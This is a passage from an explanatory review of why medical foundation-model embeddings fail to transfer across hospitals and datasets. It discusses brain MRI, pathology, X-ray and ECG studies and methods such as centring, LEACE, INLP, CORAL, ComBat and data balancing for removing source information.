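Luu and Tuchinov considered three possible causes of the failure. The first is that the embedding encodes the source, but the comparison above makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. The second is that all the embeddings in a new dataset are shifted to one side of the training data. The third is that the difference between the sequences points in another direction in the new dataset.

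An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how a displacement differs from a change of direction. In the training dataset, T1 scans average (−1, 0) and T2 scans average (1, 0), with little scatter. A linear classifier learns to predict "T2" whenever the first number is above 0. The table shows how it performs on three new datasets with equal numbers of T1 and T2 scans, before and after centring (subtracting a dataset's centre from each of its embeddings).

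| New dataset | T1 average | T2 average | Accuracy | After centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted by (5, 0) | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | 50% | 100% |
| Shifted by (0, 5) | (−1, 5) | (1, 5) | 100% | 100% |
| Sequences differ along (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | about 50% | about 50% |

In the dataset shifted by (5, 0), every scan has a first number above 0, so the classifier labels them all T2. Subtracting the dataset's centre, (5, 0), moves the averages back to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the classifier works again. The shift by (0, 5) makes the dataset just as easy to recognise but does no harm, because the classifier doesn't use the second number.

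In the last dataset the two sequences are as distinct as before, but they differ in the number that the classifier does not use. The dataset's centre is already (0, 0), the same as the training dataset's, so centring changes nothing and a logistic regression could not separate the two datasets. The only dataset that centring cannot fix is therefore the one whose source is hardest to identify.

Centring works this well only if the classes are balanced. If the dataset shifted by (5, 0) contained only T2 scans, its average would be (6, 0), so subtracting it would put every T2 scan on the classifier's boundary. Luu and Tuchinov therefore ran the test in two ways. One subtracted each dataset's plain average, which requires no labels. The other subtracted the midpoint of the averages for each sequence. This requires labels for the new dataset, so it shows only what would be possible in principle.

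Neither version significantly changed sequence transfer for any representation. Most scores fell slightly, while 3DINO's rose by 0.06. Scores from the two versions differed by at most 0.01. Luu and Tuchinov conclude that a shift of each dataset is not the cause.

That conclusion may be too strong. Seven of the 17 datasets, which supply almost two fifths of the scans, contain only one sequence each. For these datasets, both versions subtract the average of that one sequence, so T1 scans from one dataset and FLAIR scans from another end up around the same point. The description of the method implies that these datasets went through this step before training. If so, the probe was trained on misleading examples, which could have hidden some of the benefit of centring.

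### Measuring whether directions agree

Luu and Tuchinov also measured the directions themselves. Let μ(d, m) be the average embedding of sequence m in dataset d, and c(d) the midpoint of that dataset's sequence averages. The offset

o(d, m) = μ(d, m) − c(d)

describes how the sequence differs from the others in the same dataset, wherever the dataset as a whole lies. For a new dataset h, the direction consistency is

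C(h) = average over sequences m of cos( o(h, m), ō(m) )

where ō(m) is the average offset of the same sequence in the training datasets. The cosine is 1 if two offsets point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Both shifted datasets in the example have a consistency of 1, and the last has a consistency of 0.

In the real data, consistency averaged 0.11 to 0.21 for the four representations without medical foundation-model pretraining (the first four in the table), 0.30 for BrainFM, 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D. The rank correlation between consistency and transfer was 0.60 across 110 combinations of a representation and a new dataset, including three control versions of the networks. The correlation was also positive within 10 of the 11 representations, with an average of 0.57, so consistency helps to explain which datasets a given model fails on.

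Part of this correlation is built in, because the measure uses the new dataset's labels. Luu and Tuchinov therefore also calculated how well the training datasets agreed with one another. This score still correlated with how well the 11 representations later transferred (correlation 0.69, p = 0.02).

Experiments that changed the scaling of the networks' inputs provide stronger evidence than the correlations. Rescaling each scan's brightness by its percentiles, instead of by its mean and spread, raised MedicalNet's consistency from 0.21 to 0.37 and its transfer from 0.44 to 0.60. The opposite change lowered 3DINO's consistency from 0.45 to 0.34 and its transfer from 0.72 to 0.62. The networks' weights stayed the same, so at least part of the disagreement came from how the images were scaled. These experiments don't prove that the change in consistency caused the change in transfer, since the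 new scaling could have affected each separately.

Agreement in direction does not guarantee good performance on new datasets. BrainIAC had a consistency of 0.46, about the same as 3DINO, but scored only 0.50 on new datasets. Luu and Tuchinov attribute this to offsets that are small compared with the scatter of the scans. If the centres of two classes lie 0.2 on either side of a boundary and the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, a classifier is right 58% of the time, however well the directions agree. At a distance of 2, it is right 98% of the time. Small offsets can only be part of the explanation, because probes trained within a single dataset reached 0.84 with BrainIAC.

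### A partly different result for sex

Sex was available for 2,186 scans in ten of the datasets. The table shows how consistent the difference between men and women is, and the balanced accuracy (chance is 0.50) on new datasets before and after centring without labels.

| Representation | Consistency | New dataset | After centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handcrafted numbers | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
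| Untrained convolutional network | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| MedicalNet | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| SwinUNETR | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| BrainIAC | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BrainFM | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 3DINO | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Consistency again correlated with transfer, but more weakly (rank correlation 0.42). SwinUNETR is a clear exception, because its probe performed better than chance even though its consistency was near 0. Averages evidently miss some of the information a probe can use.

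For sex, unlike for the sequence, centring significantly improved results with the handcrafted numbers, and it may have helped MedicalNet and BrainFM a little. A shift between datasets therefore explains part of the failure for some representations. Datasets with only one class are less of a problem when predicting sex, which may be one reason centring helped more there than for the sequence.

Sex is also harder to read from a scan. In Rahbar's main test on ABIDE-I, the corrected score for sex was at most 0.41, a balanced accuracy of about 0.70, even though the training and test groups came from the same sites. That test used different encoders and different people, but a score of 0.65 on a new dataset may reflect weak information about sex as well as directions that differ between datasets.

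In blood-cell images, shifts seem to matter more. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* identifies a shift in the average of each feature as the largest measurable change between datasets. Standardising a new dataset by its own average and spread helped when all cell types were equally common, but lowered the F1 score by 0.07 when the mix resembled real blood, in which neutrophils dominate. A version that first predicted each cell's type and then weighted the types equally raised the score by 0.059 on average.

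This was 61% of the gain possible with the true labels, so even ideal re-centring would have added only about 0.10. The scores had fallen by 34 to 72% on the new datasets. Most of the loss therefore has some other cause. Disagreeing directions could contribute, but the study did not measure them.

### Pretraining on brains and on many organs

BrainIAC and BrainFM, the two foundation models pretrained specifically on brain MRI, did not transfer the sequence significantly better than the untrained convolutional network. Their advantages were 0.01 and 0.06. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D had advantages of 0.23 and 0.20, and both beat the untrained network on all ten datasets. The random-weight copy of 3DINO scored no better than the weaker representations, so 3DINO's advantage came from its pretraining, not its architecture.

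The amount of data does not explain the difference. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals*, BrainIAC's developers trained and validated it on nearly 49,000 brain scans. SAM-Med3D learned from only about 22,000 CT and MRI volumes. Luu and Tuchinov suggest that a model exposed to many scanners, protocols and organs has to represent contrast in a way that holds for all of them.

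Shen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary pictures fit this idea. When they pretrained only on images whose domain was easiest to identify, leaving out those that fell between domains, accuracy on the new domain dropped by 4 to 16%. These in-between images may help a network learn that two versions of the same object belong together, and a broad collection of scans probably contains more of them. But with only two models of each kind, many other differences between the models could be responsible.

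The brain models may also have been at a disadvantage because their pretraining scans had the skull removed, while 10 of the 17 datasets include it. But even on the five multi-sequence datasets without skulls, BrainIAC scored 0.55 and BrainFM 0.64, well below SAM-Med3D's 0.75 and 3DINO's 0.81. BrainFM's training also varied the contrast artificially, which might make a network less likely to represent the sequence consistently. Broad pretraining brought little advantage for sex, where 3DINO scored 0.65 and the untrained network 0.64.

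The experiment used MRI sequences as labels, so its results may not apply to diagnosis. An MRI sequence is a scanner setting that changes the entire image, while a disease may alter a small region and look different from one patient to the next. The directions for a disease could agree better or worse between hospitals than those for a sequence. Luu and Tuchinov also used only linear probes on frozen features, and a more flexible classifier or a retrained encoder might give different results.

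### When source and diagnosis are correlated

Inconsistent encoding and source shortcuts are separate failures. A classifier that relies on a source shortcut has learned to recognise the hospital, while one affected by inconsistent encoding has learned to recognise the disease in a way that works only on the training datasets. Inconsistent encoding can occur without the correlation between source and diagnosis in the training data that a shortcut requires, so it can also affect a classifier trained at a single hospital, or on hospitals with equal shares of sick patients.

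Luu and Tuchinov's results therefore don't show that embeddings are safe from shortcuts. In the ADHD experiment in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, recognising the site was enough for a perfect score, no matter how consistently the embeddings represented ADHD. The brain MRI test may itself have contained a shortcut, because six of the 17 datasets hold only T1 scans. A probe could have labelled those scans correctly in training by recognising the dataset.

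The two failures can also reinforce each other. In the opening example, 80% of patients are sick at hospital A and 10% at hospital B. Suppose the disease changes the first number of an embedding at A and the second at B. The number it changes averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, the other number averages 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A classifier for one hospital that uses only the relevant number, with a cut-off at 0, would be right 84% of the time. A single linear classifier for both hospitals has to use both numbers, even though one of them is noise at each hospital. With equal weights and the same cut-off, it would be right only 76% of the time.

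When the scan provides weaker evidence about disease, the hospital has more influence on the prediction. A typical healthy patient at A has the embedding (−1, 0). Bayes' rule gives this patient a 35% probability of disease from the first number alone, but 60% from the sum of the two numbers, because the sum is weaker evidence and no longer outweighs the high share of sick patients at A. Now suppose the disease affects a third number at hospital C. The pooled classifier doesn't respond to that number, but it still responds to whether C's scans look like A's or B's. If they look like A's, it will classify most of C's patients as sick.

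Researchers can measure the two failures separately by first training a classifier on data in which source and diagnosis are independent. Any accuracy it loses at a new hospital then has a cause other than a source shortcut, such as inconsistent encoding, a shift or different patients. Researchers can then correlate source with diagnosis in the training data and measure the further loss. Grisi and colleagues did this with prostate biopsies. The Prov-GigaPath classifier already performed close to chance on the new collection before they introduced any correlation, so most of its failure there did not depend on a shortcut between centre and diagnosis.

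## Can source information be removed from a finished model's embeddings?

Several methods can stop a linear classifier from identifying the source without retraining the foundation model. In brain MRI, they have mostly failed to improve results on new datasets, and they can delete information about the patient along with the source. Results are more encouraging in pathology and for corrections learned from repeated scans of the same people or slides.

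### Correcting the image first

In pathology, developers can try to remove the source before the encoder processes the image. Stain normalisation recolours each slide to resemble a reference slide. One common version separates brightness from colour, then adjusts each of the three resulting channels:

new value = (old value − slide average) × (reference spread / slide spread) + reference average

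Stain normalisation, which matches the average colours of slides, can make Utrecht's purple slides look like Nijmegen's, but it doesn't change sharpness, compression or fine texture. Howard and colleagues could still identify the hospital from normalised slides, and Kömen and colleagues found that hospital signatures remain in foundation-model embeddings after normalisation. The correction can also remove biological information. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei, so a slide crowded with tumour cells has a different average colour from one that is mostly fat, and matching the averages reduces that difference.

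### Five ways to correct the embedding

Other methods change the embeddings themselves. To fit them, researchers need only embeddings and a source label for each one.

ComBat, which statisticians developed for gene-expression data, treats each entry of the embedding separately. It assumes that a source s shifts the entry by γₛ and multiplies its scatter by δₛ:

x = α + b + γₛ + δₛε

Here α is the overall average, b is the effect of known traits such as age or diagnosis, and ε is what remains. ComBat estimates these quantities and reverses the source's effects:

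x′ = (x − α − b − γₛ) / δₛ + α + b

ComBat also pulls each source's estimates towards their average across all embedding entries, which prevents extreme corrections for hospitals with few patients. Before it can correct scans from a new hospital, it needs a batch of them to estimate that hospital's shift and scatter.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deletes directions instead of shifting averages. The researcher trains a linear classifier to identify the source, takes its weights w, and removes the part of each embedding that lies along them:

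x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

That classifier now gives every scan the same score. A new classifier may still identify the source from other directions, so the researcher trains one and repeats the step until the source is hard to identify or the embeddings start to lose clinical information. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the method, warns that multiplying the successive projections accumulates numerical errors, so it instead computes a single projection that removes all the directions together.

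*LEACE* (2023) provides a formula that needs no repetition:

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the embeddings, so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the directions in which the sources' averages differ, of which there are at most one fewer than the number of sources. The formula removes those directions and then undoes the whitening. All sources then have the same average embedding, and no linear classifier can predict the source better than a constant guess on the data used for fitting. Among linear methods that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least.

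*LEACE* also gives a simpler version for use when the label of every recording to be corrected is known. With hospital labels, this version moves each hospital's average embedding to the overall average, which is essentially the centring that Luu and Tuchinov tested.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) matches covariances as well as averages. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) describes it as whitening one dataset and "re-colouring" it with another's covariance. To make a new dataset resemble the training data, the formula is

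x′ = C_train^(1/2) C_new^(−1/2) (x − μ_new) + μ_train

where C and μ are each dataset's covariance matrix and average. If there are fewer scans than entries, C_new has no inverse, so the method adds a small number to its diagonal. CORAL needs scans from the new hospital but no diagnoses for them.

The adversarial method trains a small network to transform the embeddings while a second network tries to identify the source from the result. The first network minimises

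content error − λ × source error

so it improves when the second network does worse. A gradient-reversal layer between the two makes this possible in a single training run. It passes the embeddings forward unchanged but flips the sign of the correction signal on its way back. If the second network is nonlinear, the method can also remove traces of the source that do not show in averages, spreads or correlations. However, fooling one network does not prove that a new classifier would also fail.

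### Removing the source from 17 brain MRI datasets

Luu and Tuchinov applied all of these methods except ComBat to their eight brain MRI representations. They fitted each method on 16 datasets, then repeated their MRI sequence classification test on the seventeenth. The table gives the average balanced accuracy on the ten datasets with more than one sequence.

| Representation | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
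| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handcrafted numbers | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Untrained convolutional network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MedicalNet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
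| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved the result, and seven significantly worsened it. With only ten test datasets, a small benefit could have gone undetected, but nearly all the changes were for the worse.

The methods removed source information to varying degrees. For the seven networks, LEACE lowered the balanced accuracy of a source probe from between 0.84 and 0.95 to between 0.03 and 0.26, and CORAL lowered it to 0.11 or less. (With the handcrafted numbers, the probe's accuracy was still 0.84 after LEACE.) INLP left the probe's accuracy between 0.67 and 0.91, partly because Luu and Tuchinov discarded any step that lowered sequence accuracy by more than five points. The adversarial method left it between 0.72 and 0.90.

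Some of the scores after LEACE and CORAL are below the chance level of 0.06, probably because the corrections were fitted on data that included the probe's test scans. Once a correction has set a dataset's average, if the probe's training scans from that dataset are above the average, its test scans must be below it, so the probe learns the wrong direction. The source would probably be somewhat easier to identify in new scans from the same datasets.

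The clearest result comes from applying INLP to 3DINO. Removing 16 directions on average cut the source probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.67, while accuracy in identifying the sequence within the training datasets fell only from 0.95 to 0.90. Transfer to new datasets did not improve, staying at 0.72, even though most of the content survived and the source was harder to identify.

### Why removal did not help

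LEACE lowered sequence accuracy within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24 across the seven networks. Deleting 15 random directions, the same number that LEACE deleted, lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05. Luu and Tuchinov conclude that the embeddings do not store source and sequence separately. They had found that the direction separating, say, T1 from T2 scans varies between datasets. These differences help identify the dataset, so deleting them also deletes information about the sequence.

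The composition of the datasets is a second possible explanation. Six of the 17 contain only T1 scans and one contains only FLAIR scans. After LEACE, every linear score must have the same average in all the training datasets, so no linear classifier can give the FLAIR dataset a higher average "FLAIR" score than the T1 datasets. Some sequence information would therefore have been lost even if all the datasets had encoded it in the same way. The random directions don't distinguish between the two explanations, but repeating the test with only the ten mixed datasets would help.

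CORAL fails when two datasets encode the same difference along different directions, because it can match the spread of the data without knowing which scans correspond. In the earlier invented example, T1 and T2 scans differ in an embedding's first number in the training data but in its second number in the new dataset. CORAL stretches the new dataset's first number, which is only noise, until it varies as much as in the training data, and shrinks the second, which distinguishes the sequences. The classifier relies on the first number, so it is still right only about half the time.

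CORAL improved sex prediction in one case, raising balanced accuracy on new datasets from 0.51 to 0.65 with the handcrafted numbers. Centring alone raised it to 0.61. A shift between datasets had caused part of the initial failure, and both methods can correct such a shift because they measure the new dataset's own average. LEACE left accuracy at 0.52. It removes differences among the training datasets, but a new dataset may be shifted in another direction.

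### Sites that only a nonlinear classifier can find

*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* tests ComBat on the fMRI embeddings described earlier. The table shows accuracy on ADHD-200, the collection with nine sites. The linear classifier is linear discriminant analysis, and the nonlinear one is a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries.

| Embeddings | Classifier | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
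| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrainLM | linear | 94% | 29% | 67% | 66% |
| BrainLM | nonlinear | 90% | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| SwiFT | linear | 89% | 25% | 71% | 61% |
| SwiFT | nonlinear | 85% | 52% | 68% | 66% |

After ComBat, the linear classifiers did about as well as always guessing the largest site, which supplied 28% of the participants. The nonlinear classifiers did much better, so an evaluation that used only a linear probe would have missed most of the remaining site information.

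ComBat can leave such information behind because it adjusts each entry separately. Suppose two entries each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both hospitals, but their correlation is +0.8 at hospital A and −0.8 at hospital B. ComBat has nothing to adjust, and a linear classifier can't separate the hospitals. But if the entries are normally distributed and each hospital supplies half the scans, the rule "A if both entries have the same sign, otherwise B" would identify the hospital correctly 80% of the time.

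The researchers' description of diagnosis as essentially unaffected holds for BrainLM but not for SwiFT. The linear classifier on SwiFT embeddings fell ten points from 71%, to below the 64% it would have scored by always answering "healthy". Part of its original accuracy may have come from recognising sites, but ComBat may also have removed real information about ADHD, and these figures can't distinguish the two.

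Before ComBat was used to remove differences between sites, BrainLM embeddings explained 28.5% of the variation in the strength of slow activity within brain regions. Afterwards, they explained 11.5%. The researchers attribute the higher figure mainly to scanner signatures. But average age ranged from 8.8 to 16.8 years between sites, so ComBat could also have removed real effects of brain development, unless it had been set to preserve age.

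### Removing site from scans that a network must outline

Rahbar applied INLP and ComBat to frozen brain MRI encoders and tested the results at sites left out of training. At the last stage, the corrected site score, where 0 is chance, fell from 0.94 to 0.07 with INLP and to 0 with ComBat. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at new sites rose from 0.580 to 0.626 with INLP and 0.616 with ComBat, but neither gain was statistically significant. For autism, which is correlated with site in these data, ComBat did better than INLP because it could preserve the effect of diagnosis while adjusting for site.

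Rahbar suggests that removing source information helped so little because the averaged embeddings contained little clinical information in the first place. This can't be the general explanation, because Luu and Tuchinov's embeddings contained plenty of information about the sequence and removal still failed.

Removal did much more damage when the task was to outline brain structures. For this, Rahbar attached a decoder, a second network that uses the encoder's five stages to label every part of the scan. The Dice score measures how well its outline of a structure overlaps with a reference outline:

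Dice = 2 × shared volume / (predicted volume + reference volume)

Removing the site directions from only the last stage had almost no effect. Removing them from all five stages lowered the average Dice score at new sites from 0.84 to 0.18, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 0.83. Scores fell most for small structures deep in the brain. The thalamus score dropped from 0.88 to 0.04, while the score for cerebral white matter dropped from 0.89 to 0.79.

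Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy. This is plausible because scanners differ in the contrast between tissues, and a decoder needs that contrast to find boundaries. But Rahbar trained the decoder on unaltered features, and retraining it on the altered ones might have recovered some of the lost performance. Removing site information also had little room to improve results, since a decoder trained on only two sites had already scored 0.84 at new ones.

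### Erasing the disease along with the hospital

Removing source information is riskier when source and disease are correlated, which is also when a model is most likely to use source as a shortcut. In the earlier example, 80% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B are sick. Suppose one entry of the embedding averages 2 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, and the hospital has no effect on it. The entry then averages 1.6 at A and 0.2 at B, because A has more sick patients. Centring subtracts each hospital's average, so it removes this difference even though disease caused it.

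| Patients | Average before centring | Average after centring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick at A | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Healthy at A | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Sick at B | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Healthy at B | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Centring moves the midpoint between sick and healthy patients from 1 at both hospitals to −0.6 at A and 0.8 at B, so no single cut-off suits both. Sick patients at A are now only 0.6 above healthy patients at B, and these two groups supply 73% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. If the entry is normally distributed, its AUROC for disease across both hospitals falls from 0.92 to 0.74, although it remains 0.92 within each hospital.

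Centring also creates a new difference between the hospitals. Sick patients used to have the same average at A and B, but now their averages are 1.4 apart. Someone given one sick patient from each hospital could compare this entry and correctly identify the one from B 84% of the time.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear methods cannot avoid this conflict. A useful diagnostic score should average higher at hospital A because more people there are sick. If an eraser makes the hospitals' averages equal but keeps a linear disease signal, the average embedding must differ between hospitals for sick patients, healthy patients or both. An embedding that keeps this signal can therefore hide the source across the whole population or among patients with the same diagnosis, but not both.

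Their medical test concerned chest tubes rather than hospitals. Zech and colleagues had identified the tubes as a possible shortcut for detecting collapsed lung. In 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers became worse at detecting collapsed lungs.

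He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that measures how embeddings differ between patients with and without a tube, separately for those with a collapsed lung and those without, and deletes only those differences. In the example of the two hospitals, it would delete nothing, because patients with the same diagnosis have the same average embedding at both. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, while tubes remained about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis as they were with LEACE. Fitting the method requires diagnoses, but applying it to new scans does not.

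ComBat can likewise preserve information about the diagnosis if the diagnosis is included among the known traits. Both approaches need sick and healthy patients from the same source. The training data for the early COVID-19 detectors had no such source, so no calculation based on the labels could have separated the effects of the disease from those of the source.

### Where correction has helped

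*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PathoROB benchmark, reports that choosing more robust models and correcting embeddings afterwards considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors caused by differences between medical centres, but did not eliminate it.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) used gradient reversal to train an adapter that transforms frozen pathology embeddings. The hospital became much harder to identify, and disease classification stayed as good or improved, particularly on data from outside the training sources. In Luu and Tuchinov's test, however, a similar method lowered 3DINO's transfer from 0.72 to 0.51. An untrained network of the same shape lowered it only to 0.69, so the adversarial training caused most of the drop.

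These results are compatible because the studies tested different failures. PathoROB tests for source shortcuts, and hiding the centre makes those shortcuts less useful. In the brain MRI test, much of the failure seems to come from datasets that encode the sequence differently, which hiding the source can't fix. The type of recording may also matter, since tissue patches from different centres can show the same kinds of cell, while the brain MRI datasets differ in disease, age and choice of sequence.

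Cell biology is another favourable case. *Cell-DINO* describes embeddings of microscope images that researchers use to predict how a drug acts on cells. Performance was 28% lower without a whitening step to correct for differences between experimental batches. Experimenters can keep batch and drug effects separate by putting the same drugs in every batch, but hospitals can't balance their patients' diseases in the same way.

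### Scanning the same person twice

Repeated scans can separate the effects of equipment from those of patients. With only source labels, the difference between two hospitals' average embeddings combines several effects:

difference in averages = equipment effect + (share sick at A − share sick at B) × disease effect + other differences between patients

If the same people go through both scanners within a short time, the terms for disease and other patient differences cancel, leaving the equipment effect and random variation between sessions.

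Pairs also show which embedding at one scanner corresponds to which at the other. The simplest correction finds a matrix M and an offset c that minimise the total of

|M bᵢ + c − aᵢ|²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are person i's embeddings from the two scanners. In the example that defeated CORAL, the same T2 scan might be (1, 0) on the first scanner and (0, 1) on the second, while a T1 scan is (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The pairs show that the second number must take the place of the first, which the averages and covariances of two unrelated groups cannot reveal.

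FEATMAP, a method of this kind for foundation-model embeddings, learns a reusable transformation from paired data. According to the University of Chicago's *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment*, it improved the similarity of embeddings and performance on later tasks in tests across different pathology scanners and MRI field strengths. The university is promoting the technology and its description gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

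In pathology, paired data are fairly easy to collect because a laboratory can scan one slide on several machines. Such pairs capture the scanner's effect but not differences in staining or fixation, which happen before scanning. In brain imaging, people have to travel between scanners. *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI* describes a project that scanned ten healthy volunteers on six scanners each, at five sites, in 80 sessions including repeats. An unrestricted linear map between embeddings of 768 numbers has 589,824 entries in its matrix alone, so data from ten people can determine a map only if its form is strongly restricted. Scans of healthy volunteers also can't show how a scanner changes the appearance of a tumour, and the pairs can't be used to estimate the effect of a scanner that no volunteer visited.

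## Can training and data selection make a model depend less on source?

Developers who can choose the training data or change the model's weights have more options than those who can only correct finished embeddings. Several of these options have made models depend less on source. However, adding data from more hospitals can also increase this dependence, and most of the methods have not been tested on natural shortcuts at a hospital that supplied no training data.

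### When a second hospital does harm

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a seemingly obvious remedy, collecting scans from more hospitals, on the same four public chest X-ray collections as Dack and Dai. The researchers treated each collection as a hospital and trained networks to detect nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, using either one hospital's images or two hospitals' images. They tested both versions on new patients from both hospitals, so adding the second hospital's images made the training data more like the test data, which should have helped.

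They split the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each network by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. A network that misses most of the sick patients at one hospital can still have a high overall accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy will be low. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When those images replaced some of the old ones, so that the training set stayed the same size, the share was 51%.

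If disease is more common at hospital A than at B, a network that relies on the hospital should become more accurate for sick patients at A and healthy ones at B, and less accurate for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. The harm also tended to be greater when the disease was less common at the added hospital. A shortcut may not be the only reason, because adding many healthy patients also makes a network less likely to diagnose disease at either hospital. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, so in most cases the worst group was probably the sick patients at one hospital.

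Adding a hospital's data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but rarely helped them detect pneumonia, which is harder. This fits the Danish ECG finding that pooling data causes bias when the outcome is hard to predict.

A linear classifier on the disease networks' features could also tell apart hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. It did this almost perfectly for every pair of hospitals, although the same features gave only 70 to 80% accuracy for the disease. The networks can't have learned these hospitals' signatures as shortcuts. More likely, the differences run through the whole image and survive most processing, as they did in Rahbar's untrained networks. When the team trained a network to identify the hospital from a central patch of 8 × 8 pixels, it was right 73% of the time, against 25% by chance.

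### Balancing the two hospitals

Balancing makes the disease equally common at every source in the training data. In the opening example, 800 of 1,000 patients at hospital A are sick, compared with 100 of 1,000 at hospital B. Compton and colleagues keep every patient from the hospital with the higher disease rate and drop healthy patients from the other until the rates match. To reach 80% at B, a researcher would keep all 100 sick patients but only 25 of the 900 healthy ones.

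Reweighting keeps every patient but makes some count more. It groups patients by hospital and diagnosis, then gives each patient a weight equal to the size their group would have if hospital and diagnosis were independent, divided by its actual size.

| | Sick at A | Healthy at A | Sick at B | Healthy at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original patients | 800 | 200 | 100 | 900 |
| Patients left after dropping | 800 | 200 | 100 | 25 |
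| Weight of each patient in reweighting | 0.56 | 2.75 | 4.50 | 0.61 |

Either way, Cramér's V between hospital and diagnosis falls from 0.70 to 0, and a classifier given only the hospital has an AUROC of 0.5. Dropping patients discards 875 of the 2,000 and leaves a training set that is 80% sick, so the classifier will overestimate the risk at most other hospitals until someone converts its odds as described earlier. Reweighting keeps every patient, but each sick patient at B counts as 4.5 people, so a few unusual ones can sway the result. The weights also have less effect on a classifier that can fit every training example perfectly, as a linear classifier on a long embedding often can.

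Compton and colleagues tested balancing by dropping patients, but not by reweighting them. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had made the result worse, balancing improved on the unbalanced pair 45 times, but only 33 of those balanced pairs beat training on one hospital alone. In the 61 cases where adding the data had not made the result worse, balancing did so 26 times, probably because it discarded data. Overall, a balanced pair did worse than a single hospital in 27% of comparisons, or 16% when all the training sets were the same size. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the hospital, since dropping healthy patients also makes a network more likely to diagnose disease.

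Even when no data is lost, balancing can fail if the classifier can't tell which hospital a scan came from. Suppose disease adds 1 to a scan's brightness and hospital B's scanner also adds 1. A scan with a brightness of 1 then comes from either a sick patient at hospital A or a healthy patient at hospital B. If nothing else in the image reveals the hospital, the best diagnosis depends on which of these is more common, so a classifier fitted to balanced data can go wrong when the mix of patients changes. If the image did reveal the hospital, the classifier could correct for the scanner's effect, so hiding the source can sometimes make diagnosis worse. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the hospital was a little harder to identify from the network's features (93% accuracy, against 99%). This is weak evidence, because it comes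 from only one label out of nine.

Balancing also requires every source to have both sick and healthy patients, so it cannot be used for collections like the Chinese cancer cases in the Newfoundland mammography study.

### Pretraining on several ECG cohorts

The choice of data matters in pretraining too. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) used 5.2 million ECGs from two American hospital systems, a Brazilian cohort and a hospital in Shanghai. They pretrained a separate network on each cohort and another on all four, an approach they call CAPE, then trained small classifiers on the frozen embeddings to predict age and sex.

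When the classifier's training and test patients came from the same cohort, the network pretrained on all four cohorts did best. Its age estimates were off by an average of 7.9 years, compared with 8.2 to 8.4 for the others, and its AUROC for sex was 0.955, compared with 0.924 to 0.942. The network pretrained on 127,000 patients from a Boston hospital did better than the one pretrained on 425,000 Brazilian patients, perhaps because people in hospital have more varied heart signals.

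The results were very different when Khattak and colleagues trained the classifiers only on Boston patients and tested them elsewhere. The table compares pretraining in which each batch mixed ECGs from all four cohorts with pretraining in which each batch came from just one of them.

| Test cohort | In pretraining? | Age error, mixed batches | Age error, single-cohort batches | Sex AUROC, mixed batches | Sex AUROC, single-cohort batches |
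| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | yes | 7.9 | 7.8 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Brazil | yes | 24.2 | 8.0 | 0.600 | 0.935 |
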